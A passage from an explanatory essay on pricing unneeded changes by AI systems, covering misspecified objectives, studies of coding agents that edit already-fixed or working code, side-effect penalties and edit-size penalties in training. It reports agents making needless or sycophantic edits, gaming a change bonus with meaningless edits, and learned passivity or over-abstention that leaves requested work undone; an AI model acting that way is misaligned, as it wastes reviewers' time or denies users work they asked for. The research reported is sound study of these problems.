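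In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalize Stuart Russell's point that variables left out of an objective often end up at extreme values. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, but the objective counts only some of them, and limited resources keep the system from raising them all at once. They prove that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the system could improve its score by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one that counts.

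Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the objective counts only the first two. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose the service starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, neither can fall below zero, and the two counted attributes move together, as do the two uncounted ones.

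| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Score on the objective | Total value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the service improves, because revenue and engagement were too low. After the second row, the score keeps rising while the total value falls. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works on reducing such harm by limiting how hard a system optimizes. Stopping at the second row would be ideal here, but nothing in the score shows when to stop.

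How bad the end state gets depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. In the table, the service ends up only slightly worse than it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's stronger theorem, in which losses can be unlimited, applies only when an omitted attribute can fall to a disastrous level.

Their argument also applies only where harming an omitted attribute helps the score. Renaming 40 variables doesn't help a patch pass its tests, so SWE-bench neither rewards nor penalizes it. But an agent that is unsure whether its patch will pass the tests, like the enchanted broom, has a reason to add any code that might slightly raise its chance of passing, however long that code takes to review.

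Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the problem disappears if the system keeps every attribute the score omits constant, because any gain in the score is then a real gain. *Agent-Diff* similarly marks a task as failed if there is any unexplained change. Outside a benchmark, this is hard because nobody can list everything that people value.

### Scores that already charge for unwanted changes

A few earlier scores did count unwanted changes. AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday apps, checks the final state for unexpected changes as well as for the result the user wanted. *Task Success Is Not Enough* calls it the closest earlier benchmark to SABench.

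Researchers who build grammar-correction software have charged for unnecessary edits for longer. Their usual score, F0.5, combines precision, the share of the system's edits that are right, with recall, the share of the errors that it fixes. F0.5 gives more weight to precision:

F0.5 = 1.25 × right edits / (1.25 × right edits + 0.25 × missed errors + wrong edits)

In the denominator of the F0.5 score, a wrong edit counts as much as four missed errors. Suppose a text has 100 errors. A cautious system makes 50 edits and gets 40 right, while an eager one makes 160 and gets 80 right. The cautious system scores 0.67 and the eager one 0.54. Under the more common F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, the eager system scores higher, at 0.62 to 0.53.

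F0.5 also implies a threshold for making an edit. An extra edit with probability *p* of being right adds an average of 1.25*p* to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score only if 1.25*p* is greater than the current score. For the cautious system, *p* must be above 53% under F0.5 but only above 27% under F1.

The four-to-one ratio is a convention, and nobody derived it from how much a wrong edit harms a writer. F0.5 also gives every correct edit the same credit, so a system earns as much for moving a comma as for repairing an unintelligible sentence.

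## Do coding agents make changes nobody needed?

SWE-bench can't measure whether an agent leaves code alone when it should, but three studies from 2026 tested for unneeded changes directly. Their results seem to conflict. Agents often edited code that already worked, and models rewrote much more of a function than fixing the bug required. But when agents repaired real bugs, the share of their code needed to pass the tests was about the same as in the developers' own fixes.

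### Bugs that someone has already fixed

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, built a benchmark called FixedBench from 200 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that software engineers had checked by hand. They applied the developer's fix before the agent started work, but still gave the agent the original bug report. The right response was abstention, meaning deliberately submitting no change because none was needed. Agents could add tests, comments or documentation without penalty, but any other change to the code counted as a failure.

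Outdated reports are common in real projects. Gloaguen and colleagues cite research in which duplicates made up as much as 49% of bug reports.

The agents could run the program and read the project's history, where the latest entry was the fix. Even so, the five models changed working code in 35–65% of cases. The table shows how often two of them correctly abstained under different instructions.

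| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it, or change nothing if it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Telling an agent to reproduce the bug wasn't enough to prevent unnecessary edits. Under each of the last two instructions, Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged in about 80% of runs that the bug was already fixed. But without explicit permission to change nothing, it left the code unchanged in only 65.5% of runs, so it must sometimes have edited the code after finding nothing wrong with it. These figures are approximate because a language model classified the runs, and its labels didn't always match those of human readers.

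When Sonnet 4.6 failed to abstain after seeing only the bug report, it usually fixed some other supposed problem (87% of failed runs). In 47% of failed runs, it made an edit that didn't change the program's behavior. Some runs included both.

More reasoning made little difference. GPT-5.4 mini abstained 61.5% of the time at its lowest reasoning setting and 65.8% at its highest, a gap smaller than the margin of error of about seven points. Clearer evidence that the bug was already fixed helped more. The abstention rate rose to 70.0% when the project already contained a test for the bug, and fell to 52.5% when Gloaguen and colleagues removed the project's history and left the agent to install the program itself.

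The percentages also depend on the choice of tasks. ETH SRI, a research group at ETH Zurich, had earlier published a pilot version with 235 tasks, more than half of them from newer and less popular projects. On those 235 tasks, GPT-5.4 mini abstained only 24% of the time by default and 77% with permission. *Coding Agents Aren't Broken. The Instructions Are* (2026), a blog post written in reply, blames the instructions. One sentence can indeed change the result a great deal, but the same sentence also makes agents miss necessary work.

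### What permission to abstain costs

Gloaguen and colleagues tested this with 150 bugs that a weaker model had tried and failed to fix. They left the failed patch in place, so the agent should have kept working, but GPT-5.4 mini abstained in 77.3% of cases by default and 93.6% when permitted to change nothing. Sonnet 4.6 abstained in 70.7% and 81.3%, respectively.

By default, both models abstained more often when the code was still broken than when it was already fixed. This comparison is rough because the tasks differed and the half-fixed bugs were probably harder. But it suggests that the models were poor at telling whether a repair was finished, and that the instruction mostly made them more reluctant to act in either case. The instruction did no measurable harm on ordinary bugs that nobody had touched.

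A net objective can weigh the two effects. Suppose a maintainer takes 20 minutes to review each patch, as in the ten-fault example. For every 100 already-fixed bugs, permission to abstain prevents 28 needless patches from GPT-5.4 mini, which saves 560 minutes. For every 100 half-fixed bugs, it prevents about 16 patches and saves 326 minutes, but successful repairs fall from 5.3 to 2.9. Even if every bug were half-fixed, permission to abstain would be worthwhile unless a repair was worth more than about 136 minutes of review time.

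The drop of 2.4 repairs is smaller than its margin of error, so the true break-even value could be very different. The calculation also leaves out the harm when an agent wrongly says a bug is gone and someone closes the bug report.

Agents may be able to reduce both kinds of error at once. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tested newer Gemini models on coding tasks in which a simulated user sometimes complained about correct code. The models edited files after 56–80% of these mistaken complaints, but most of the edits broke nothing that tests could detect. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, edited after 80% of the complaints but broke working code after only 5%.

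Instructions to stand firm had the same drawback as permission to abstain. They led Gemini 3.5 Flash to leave its code unchanged after 54–70% of valid bug reports. As an alternative, Bui had the agent write down what it had checked, and how confident it was, before it read the user's message. The models then edited after 23–50% of mistaken complaints, and Gemini 3.5 Flash still tried to fix all 11 valid bugs.

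In a separate test on written reports and calculations, models spoiled 54.7% of correct drafts after a mistaken complaint. Notes made before the complaint cut this to 12.0%, but notes made afterwards cut it only to 45.3%. The samples were small, and real users often mix valid and mistaken points in one message.

### How much of a function does a small bug put at risk?

Even when a change is needed, an agent can over-edit, changing more of the existing work than the requested repair needs. To measure this, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 working Python functions, which averaged about ten lines. Undoing the bugs gives a known minimal repair, which changes a single token in half of the functions and never more than two lines.

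Zhu and colleagues compare two versions of a function by counting the fewest tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Dividing this count by the number of tokens in the longer version gives a distance *d* between 0 and 1. The excess edit distance is then:

excess = *d*(model's repair, buggy function) − *d*(minimal repair, buggy function)

Suppose one token in a 100-token function is wrong. The minimal repair has a distance of 1/100, or 0.01. A model that corrects the token and adds 25 new ones has made 26 changes, and its version has 125 tokens, so its distance is 26/125, or 0.208. Its excess over the minimal repair is 0.198. If the model had added only 15 tokens, the excess would have been 0.129.

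These two cases are close to the study's averages. Across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the average excess was 0.195 when the request ended with "Fix and complete my function." When Zhu and colleagues added "but keep as much of the original code as possible," the excess fell in all 50 combinations, to an average of 0.131. The share of repairs that passed the tests rose from 81.5% to 83.7%.

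On average, the additional code didn't make the repairs more reliable. Differences between models are consistent with this. Without the added request or extra reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 91.8% of the tasks with an excess of 0.07, while GPT-5.5 passed 80.8% with an excess of 0.30. In one function that needed a one-line correction, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including checks for invalid input and missing values.

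Defensive checks of this kind were the most common form of over-editing. Zhu and colleagues used a model to classify the 530 passing repairs with the largest excess from five leading models. It labeled 64% of them as adding unnecessary checks or fallbacks and 63% as rewriting the method of calculation. About 35% changed the function's output or its effects on other data, which could disrupt programs that rely on it.

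A large edit isn't always wasteful, because a bug can have several good repairs. When a person examined 100 repairs with a high excess, 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternatives and four were unclear. But the measure does reflect what reviewers care about. When three experienced developers compared pairs of repairs, they found the one with the smaller excess easier to review in 94.8% of the pairs where most of them had a preference.

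The study's request to "complete" the function may have encouraged some of the additions. The study also didn't have human developers do the same task, so we don't know how much they would have changed.

Models still make many unneeded changes when asked to keep edits small. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) told nine models to change as little as possible when repairing programs with up to four planted one-line bugs. It measured precision, roughly the share of changed lines that the repair needed, with an allowance of two extra lines per bug. No model's precision exceeded 72%. GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests on 76% of the programs, but its precision was only 40%.

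Asking for minimal patches may help even less in large projects. In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) examined successful patches from 28 repair systems on SWE-bench Verified. The typical system changed 122% more lines than the developers had, and prompts asking for minimal patches hardly reduced this.

### Large patches made of needed code

A patch can be large because the agent added tests or because the repair needs more code. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) therefore checks whether each part of a patch was needed. The study used 7,660 successful runs by 18 models, of which 6,728 came from SWE-bench Verified and the rest from DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks that mostly involve building new features.

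They divided each patch into blocks of neighboring changed lines, removed one block at a time and ran the task's tests again. A block was needed if a test failed without it. They did the same with the developers' patches, which gives the human comparison that FixedBench and the planted-bug experiments lack.

On SWE-bench Verified, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, in line with what Luo and colleagues found. Most of the difference came from tests. The ratio was 1.09 outside test files and 0.86 for code alone. Goel and colleagues' comparison may also inflate the 2.33, because the developers' patches seem to exclude the tests they wrote.

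The added tests were useful, though someone still has to read them. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in the repaired code. The agents' tests caught 68% of them, while the existing tests in the same files caught 46%. About 5% of the bugs got past the task's own tests and were caught only by tests the agents had added or strengthened.

On average, 88.7% of the code blocks in agents' patches were needed, compared with 86.4% in developers' patches. Eleven of the 18 models left less unneeded code than developers did, four left about as much, and three versions of Gemini Flash left more. On DeepSWE, the shares were close, at 79.7% for agents and 78.5% for developers.

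A patch with one block of code always scores 100%, because removing that block undoes the repair. About half of the developers' patches had only one block. Among patches with several blocks, the averages on SWE-bench Verified fell to about 75% for agents and 73% for developers.

### What counts as needed

Tests can miss behavior that matters, so Goel and colleagues also had a language model write short scripts for each block that seemed unneeded. The scripts compared how the program behaved with the block, without it, and with the developer's fix. These comparisons allow two broader definitions of a needed block.

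| A block counts as needed if removing it... | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| makes one of the task's tests fail | 88.7% | 86.4% |
| makes a test fail or removes behavior that the developer's fix also has | 92.5% | 97.0% |
| makes a test fail or changes the program's behavior in any way | 97.8% | 97.0% |

Agents do slightly better than developers under the first and last definitions and worse under the middle one, which favors developers. If removing a block of the developer's code changes the program's behavior, the block automatically matches the developer's fix and counts as needed, whereas an agent's block has to match a fix the agent never saw.

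The last definition is too lenient for agents and developers alike, because it accepts any new behavior, wanted or not. Of the agents' blocks that weren't needed to pass the tests, 35% reproduced something in the developer's fix and 11% had no visible effect. Another 45% introduced behavior that the developer's fix didn't have, such as raising an error for an unusual input. Whether agents over-edit more than developers depends mostly on whether users wanted those changes, and Goel and colleagues didn't ask any users. Tests alone can't settle the question, since maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing patches in the experiment described in the last section.

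The amount of unneeded code differed more between models than it did, on average, between agents and developers. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved almost the same share of SWE-bench Verified, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded blocks per task and Sonnet left 0.34. Across the 18 models on this benchmark, success rates and unneeded code were unrelated, but on DeepSWE, models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code.

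### Removing the excess afterwards

Few of the unneeded blocks of code were debugging leftovers that a simple clean-up could remove. Goel and colleagues traced only 154 of the 3,987 blocks, about 4%, to steps in which the agent was exploring or testing ideas. The agents wrote most of the rest as part of the repair itself, so stopping an agent as soon as its own tests passed made almost no difference.

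Two other methods did remove unneeded code. In an audit, the model had to justify each change in its finished patch or drop it. In pruning, software deleted every block that could be removed without making the agent's tests or the project's existing tests fail. The table uses the middle definition of a needed block.

| Method | Unneeded blocks removed | Share of deletions that were correct | Patches that still worked |
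|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | 35.5% | 65.7% | 98.2% |
| Pruning | 67.3% | 46.3% | 89.1% |

Pruning removes more of the unneeded code but is probably not worth using. On the 2,495 patches where it could run, it removed about 400 unneeded blocks and broke about 272 patches, or roughly three blocks removed for every two patches broken. This is worthwhile only if an unneeded block does at least two thirds as much harm as a broken patch. The audit removed 813 unneeded blocks and broke at most about 114 patches, or at least seven blocks removed for each patch broken.

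Both methods also deleted more than 400 blocks that were needed, and tests may have missed some of the damage. Like permission to abstain, these methods reduce one kind of error but increase another, so choosing between them requires deciding how much weight to give each kind of error.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Task | What counts as unneeded | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | A bug that someone has already fixed | Any change to the code | Agents made one in 35–65% of cases |
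| Zhu and colleagues | A planted bug in a short function | Changes beyond undoing the bug | Average excess of 0.195, or 0.131 with a request to preserve code |
| Goel and colleagues | A real bug or a new feature | Code that tests don't need | 11.3% of agents' code blocks and 13.6% of developers' on SWE-bench Verified |

An agent can be bad at deciding whether to act and still write repairs that change little beyond what is needed. Goel and colleagues studied only successful runs on tasks that needed a change, so we can't tell from their data what the same agents would do with an outdated bug report. A planted one-token bug also leaves more room for unnecessary changes than a real bug, which may need several connected changes.

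Another difference is that none of the 18 models in Goel and colleagues' main study appears in the other two studies, and most are newer. Newer models may over-edit less, but that can't fully explain the results, because Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the older models, left about as much unneeded code as developers did.

GPT-5.3 Codex allows a more direct comparison because it was run on two benchmarks. On FixedBench, it made needless changes in at least a third of cases. Goel and colleagues ran it on SWE-bench Pro, where 59.7% of its code blocks were needed to pass the tests, compared with 48.1% of the developers'. The software around the model differed between the two benchmarks, and much of the developers' code on SWE-bench Pro isn't needed to pass the tests. Still, the comparison suggests that the type of task matters at least as much as the age of the model.

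Bui's results show that newer Gemini models still act needlessly. None of these studies tests the newest Claude or GPT models on bugs that are already fixed.

### Is the missing cost to blame?

These patterns are roughly what a gross objective would produce. If every training task needs a change, an agent never earns reward by leaving the code alone, so training encourages it to edit whenever it receives a bug report. But extra code inside a working repair, like the 40 renamed variables in the last section, usually leaves a test-based reward unchanged, so there is less reason to expect agents to write more of it than people do.

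The effect of instructions also fits this account. Telling the agent it may abstain implies that leaving the code alone can count as success, and asking it to preserve code implies that changes count against it. Both instructions reduced unneeded changes without retraining.

None of these comparisons changed the reward, so they can't show that a missing cost caused the behavior. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest the cause is training on tasks that always need a change, but they didn't test this. An agent might also edit working code because it trusts the user, who has just reported a bug. ETH SRI's pilot gives this explanation some support, because abstention there tracked the models' tendency to challenge nonsensical requests on another benchmark, not their coding ability. Models may also have learned to add defensive checks from human code that contains many of them.

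The studies also don't measure the harm that needless changes do in minutes, money or broken programs, which a penalty for intervening would need to reflect. Adding a redundant check to a private script wastes very little, while the same edit in a widely used library could take hours to review. To find out whether agents make needless changes because their training doesn't penalize intervening, researchers have to add a penalty to the reward, keep the rest of the training the same and see whether the changes stop.

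## What happens when a price on change is put into training?

Before language models could repair software, researchers were already penalizing AI systems for the changes they made. The early penalties targeted side effects, which are changes a task doesn't require, such as breaking a vase. Newer methods penalize coding models based on the size of their edits. Some experiments with these methods change only the reward, so they can test whether a missing penalty causes over-editing.

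### Penalties for side effects

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward at every step:

total reward = task reward − *β* × *d*(actual state, baseline state)

Here *d* measures how far the world is from a baseline, and *β* sets how heavily that distance is penalized. Unlike a ban on irreversible changes, a penalty lets an agent make such a change, such as breaking eggs for an omelette, when the result is worth more than the penalty.

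A simple choice for *d* is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a box blocks the agent's way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. A slightly longer route pushes it to the side, where the agent can push it back later. But after pushing it back, the agent would be on the other side of the box, so neither route lets it restore the exact original state. Both routes therefore get the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shorter one.

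Relative reachability instead measures how many states the agent has put out of reach. Suppose there are 100 possible states, and the agent could reach all of them if it did nothing, 90 after pushing the box aside and 40 after pushing it into the corner. The penalties for the two pushes are 0.1 and 0.6. If *β* is 1, the agent should take the longer route unless the shortcut earns more than 0.5 in extra reward. In the experiments, agents with this measure and a suitable baseline avoided pushing the box into the corner.

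Turner and colleagues' *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) measures a different kind of loss. The agent has a set of extra goals that it doesn't pursue, and it is penalized for any increase or decrease in how well it could achieve them. The reasoning is that an agent that can still pursue many goals can probably still pursue the right one if its designers made a mistake in the reward. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that even random extra goals made agents cautious without making them useless.

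In these methods, the designer must choose the price in advance. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the price while the system runs, which gives a guarantee about how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. The paper also extends the penalty from extra goals to any scoring function.

### Why the baseline is doing nothing

The most obvious baseline is the agent's starting state. In another gridworld, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt toward a hungry person. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent penalized for departures from the starting state takes the dish off the belt, even though this doesn't help with its task.

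If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the person eats the sushi either way and the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. Suppose the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline and is penalized at every later step. The agent can avoid those penalties by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt to break. Similarly, a repair agent penalized every day for the difference between the repaired program and the broken one would have a reason to restore the bug after getting credit for the fix.

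Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action. This penalizes the agent for the rescue only once. To catch actions whose harm comes later, such as putting a vase on the belt, the method also simulates what would follow if the agent did nothing from then on.

These penalties mostly charge for lost options, which makes them a poor fit for code. A team can undo almost any edit, so 40 needless renames would remove hardly any options, but someone would still have to review them. The code repair methods instead penalize the size of the edit.

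### Charging only for correct repairs

In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models plant bugs in working programs and then trained them to fix those bugs. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each repair several times and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely.

When the reward counted only correctness, the models passed more tests but also rewrote more and more of each program. Ke and colleagues therefore added a price:

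reward for an incorrect repair = 0

reward for a correct repair = 1 − *β* × *P* if enough of the group is correct, otherwise 1

*P* lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for attempts that change more lines than the other correct attempts in the group. The main Python result came from training with a *β* of 0.05, with the price applied only when at least 80% of the attempts were correct.

This gate keeps the price from shrinking edits before the model can fix the bug. Suppose two of ten attempts succeed, one by changing 3 lines and the other by changing 12. With the gate, both score 1, so the model learns equally from each. The model starts to favor shorter fixes only when at least eight of the ten attempts succeed.

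The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on Python and on Verilog, a language for designing chips. A repair counts as precise if it passes the tests and changes no more than the reference repair does.

| Version of the model | Python: correct | Python: precise | Verilog: correct | Verilog: precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| No extra training, asked for minimal changes | 87.2% | 66.5% | 57.1% | 38.0% |
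| Reward for correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Reward with a price on edit size | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

The last two versions had the same training data, number of steps and settings, so the difference comes from the reward. For this model, leaving out the penalty for editing caused over-editing, and adding it did not reduce correctness. A model with 3 billion parameters lost 1.5 percentage points of correctness on Python but gained almost 5 on Verilog, and its precise repairs roughly doubled in both languages.

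The gate made little difference at this value of *β*. Without it, correctness on Python was 90.7% and precision was 81.7%. Raising *β* to 0.25 with the gate in place lowered correctness to 88.8% and precision to 77.9%.

A price of 0.05 can have such a large effect because the standard version of this training divides each score's distance from the group's average by the spread of scores in the group. When every attempt is correct, the scores differ only because of edit size, and dividing by their small spread gives even small differences a strong influence.

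### Does the habit carry over to new bugs?

Zhu and colleagues compared four ways of teaching small repairs to a model with 4 billion parameters, using 4,141 programs with planted bugs. The first was supervised learning, in which the model imitates the reference repairs. In the second, it imitated the smallest of its own successful repairs, and in the third, it learned to prefer its smallest successful repair to its largest. The fourth was reinforcement learning with this reward:

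reward for a passing repair = 0.1 − excess edit distance

reward for a failing repair = −0.2

They then tested the models on the types of bug in the training data and on 20 types missing from it. The last column shows results on a separate test of general coding ability, on which the original model scored 32.6%.

| Training method | Familiar bugs: passed | Unfamiliar bugs: passed | Unfamiliar bugs: excess | General coding |
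|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate reference repairs | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Imitate own smallest repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Prefer smallest to largest | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

The model that imitated reference repairs seems to have learned to reverse particular kinds of bug. Its excess editing on unfamiliar bugs looks low only because the average leaves out the 54% of repairs that failed. Reinforcement learning gave the smallest edits among the three methods that still worked on new bugs, and it was the only one that didn't weaken general coding ability.

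Zhu and colleagues also tried a reward for correctness alone, which gave a pass rate of 73.5% and an excess of 0.189. Compared with that, penalizing changes cut the excess by almost three quarters and raised the pass rate. On real bugs in Java programs, the trained model changed 35 tokens on average, down from 52 before training, and its pass rate fell slightly, from 7.4% to 7.0%. It repaired so few of these bugs that the result is weak evidence of how stronger models would behave.

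This penalty is much steeper than the one in PRepair, where a correct repair always scores at least 0.95. Here a passing repair with an excess above 0.3 scores less than a failed one. If the model can fix a bug only by rewriting an extra third of the function, it earns more reward by leaving the bug in place.

### Adjusting the price to the request

A fixed penalty per changed line penalizes large edits even when the request needs them. *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by comparing the model's edit with the one a developer made for the same request.

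They began by having five models edit functions that the same five models had written. The four models with downloadable weights usually made larger edits to other models' code than to their own, in 14 of 16 pairings. Zhong and colleagues then trained the heaviest editor, Olmo3 7B, with a reward that multiplies two scores:

reward = [1 / (1 + 0.33 × *D*(model)/*D*(developer))] × execution score

*D* = (changed characters + 1) × (changed lines + 1). The execution score gives 0.2 if the code builds (turns into a working program), up to 0.4 for passing tests that the old function already passed, and up to 0.4 for passing tests that the old function failed.

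Training roughly halved the average size of the edits. On functions written by Qwen3.5, the average fell from 413 characters to 233, and the share of edits that passed every test rose from 16.9% to 19.1%. That share also rose on functions written by three other models, but fell from 24.1% to 20.3% on Olmo's own functions.

The effect was smaller on tasks that both the original and the trained model solved. Edits to functions written by Qwen shrank from 93 characters to 74 on these tasks, while edits to functions written by a larger Olmo model stayed about the same size. Part of the overall reduction came from the 19.94% of responses that changed nothing. Zhong and colleagues had removed all tasks where the old function already passed the new tests, so none of these responses fulfilled the request.

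### Learned passivity

The unchanged functions are a sign of learned passivity, which can develop when a model fails often early in training. If a failed attempt scores less than no attempt, the model can raise its average score by doing nothing. It then makes fewer attempts, so it has fewer successes to learn from.

The condition is Horvitz's threshold again. If success scores *S*, failure scores *F* and doing nothing scores *N*, trying is better only when the chance of success is above:

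(*N* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*)

Under CROCODIL's formula, an unchanged function that still builds scores about 0.6, because it keeps the full credit for small edits, for building and for the old tests. A correct edit as large as the developer's scores 0.75. If a failed edit doesn't build, it scores zero, so attempting an edit raises the expected score only when the chance of success is above 80%. If the failed edit is as large as the developer's but builds and passes the old tests, it scores 0.45, and the threshold falls to 50%. The original model passed every test on only 12–24% of tasks. A correct edit with about 40% more characters and lines than the developer's scores below 0.6, which is worse than leaving the function unchanged.

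Often the unchanged function doesn't build because the rest of the program has changed, so doing nothing scores zero. But even if it builds only a third of the time, doing nothing scores 0.2 on average. An edit that wouldn't build if it went wrong then needs a 27% chance of success to match that.

Some of this caution may have been sensible. Of the Qwen functions that the trained model left alone, 34% built unchanged, while only 24% built after the original model edited them. But Zhong and colleagues found that the trained model also often failed to carry a requested rename through a function, an easy edit that the original model could make.

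CROCODIL's multiplication protects against one shortcut, since a tiny edit that breaks the build earns nothing. PRepair and Zhu and colleagues prevent passivity more completely. Every program they train on is broken, so an unchanged program fails the tests and scores the same as a failed repair (*N* = *F*), which makes the threshold zero. In PRepair, trying is never worse than doing nothing, however rarely the model succeeds. The same is true in Zhu and colleagues' training as long as the excess stays below 0.3.

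This protection has a drawback, because a threshold of zero doesn't discourage a model from submitting a repair that will almost certainly fail. In practice, someone has to review that repair. If a review takes 20 minutes and a successful repair saves 100 minutes, the model should submit a repair only when its chance of success is above 20%.

### Training on cases that need no edit

GitHub Copilot's inline model suggests edits while a programmer types, usually without a request, so it is often best to suggest nothing. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) makes this a design principle, "Earn each intervention".

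Microsoft first trained the model to imitate 17,454 examples, 45% of which had no edit as the right output. In the reinforcement learning that followed, no edit was the right output in 20.9% of 65,914 examples. Each response scored 1 or 0. If the reference answer was no edit, any edit scored 0. If the reference contained an edit but the model abstained, a separate language model judged whether abstaining was reasonable. Abstaining needed a mark of 0.5 to pass, while an edit needed 0.8. Microsoft found that grading abstention leniently in ambiguous cases led to models that worked better for real users.

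With these scores, the model should suggest an edit when the edit is more likely to pass than abstaining is. The threshold therefore depends on how likely the grader is to pass an abstention, which can differ from case to case. A model that always abstained would score well on ambiguous cases but fail when an edit was clearly needed. Training also skipped tasks that the current model nearly always failed, with lower limits of 20–50% depending on the type of data, so the model had little chance to learn to give up from hopeless tasks.

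Microsoft tested the model on recorded suggestions that programmers had accepted or rejected. After the first stage of training, the model withheld an edit 1.59 times as often where programmers had rejected a suggestion as where they had accepted one. After reinforcement learning, the ratio was 2.23. Accuracy also rose, from 79.6% to 92.0% on completing single lines and from 53.9% to 75.9% on longer passages. Much of the training changed between these stages, so the gains can't be credited to the no-edit examples alone.

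Microsoft also tried rewarding change, with a bonus for responses that contained several edits, but later dropped the bonus. The models began adding meaningless edits, such as trivial comments. A grader accepted a median of 30.7% of suggestions from nine models trained with the bonus, compared with 34.4% from nine trained without it.

The results with real users are less clear. With the final model alone, users dismissed 12% more suggestions than with the pair of models it replaced. Together with changes to the editor, the model reduced dismissals by 10%, but this result isn't significant after correcting for the number of measures tested. The clearest improvement, a 22% drop in dismissals, came when the editor stopped showing ignored suggestions again in another form. Both groups in that experiment used the same model.

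### Smaller edits or fewer interventions?

Penalizing edit size and training a model to abstain can have quite different results. Copilot's model learned when to suggest nothing, but its reward had no general penalty on size. Microsoft later trained it to write more complete suggestions, and the average insertion grew from 38 characters to 59.

| Method | Score for changing nothing when a change is needed | Training cases where no change is right | What the model learns |
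|---|---|---|---|
| PRepair | 0, the same as a failed repair | None | To make smaller repairs |
| Zhu and colleagues' reinforcement learning | −0.2, the same as a failed repair | None | To make smaller repairs |
| CROCODIL | About 0.6 if the code still builds | None | To make smaller edits, and sometimes to ignore the request |
| Copilot | 1 or 0, depending on the grader | 20.9% in reinforcement learning | When to suggest an edit |

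PRepair and Zhu and colleagues do not teach models to leave working programs alone, and the reason is their training examples more than their rewards. In PRepair, Ke and colleagues removed any program that still passed its tests after a model had tried to plant a bug in it. If they had kept these programs, returning one unchanged would have earned the highest score in its group, because it would have been correct with the smallest possible edit. Under Zhu and colleagues' reward, leaving a working program alone would score 0.1 and any needless edit would score less.

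The same rewards could therefore teach a model to leave working code alone if the training data included some. Neither study tried this or tested its models on code that had already been fixed, so we don't know whether learning to make small repairs makes a model any better at recognizing when no repair is needed.

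## Where does the price come from?

The training penalties in the last section are in units of reward. A weight of 0.05 can teach a model to make smaller edits, but it doesn't show whether a repair that saves users ten minutes is worth a reviewer's time. To judge that, we need the price in the same unit as the benefit.

| Source of the price | What it is based on | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Logged review time, faults and downtime | Whoever chooses what to log |
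| A stated trade-off | How many needless actions someone would accept for one useful one | The person who answers |
| Past choices | Which problems experts fixed and which they left alone | The experts, usually without meaning to |
| A budget | The value of the last intervention that fits | Whoever sets the limit |
| Written instructions | Words such as "proportionate" | The author, and the model that interprets them |

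### Measuring what a change costs

Suppose a team logs 200 repairs by its maintenance agent. Reviewing them took 3,000 minutes. The team rolled back ten of them, restoring the previous version, and each rollback took an hour. One repair caused an outage that wasted 400 minutes of users' time.

price per repair = (3,000 + 10 × 60 + 400) / 200 = 20 minutes

Review time is the largest part of this price. It is also the most reliable part, because the team has 200 observations of it. The team observed only one outage. With no outages the price would have been 18 minutes, and with three it would have been 24.

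The average can be wrong for small repairs. Suppose half of the repairs were small and took 8 minutes to review, while the rest took 22. If rollbacks and outages were equally common in both halves, a small repair would cost about 13 minutes. Charging 20 minutes would block small repairs that save 15.

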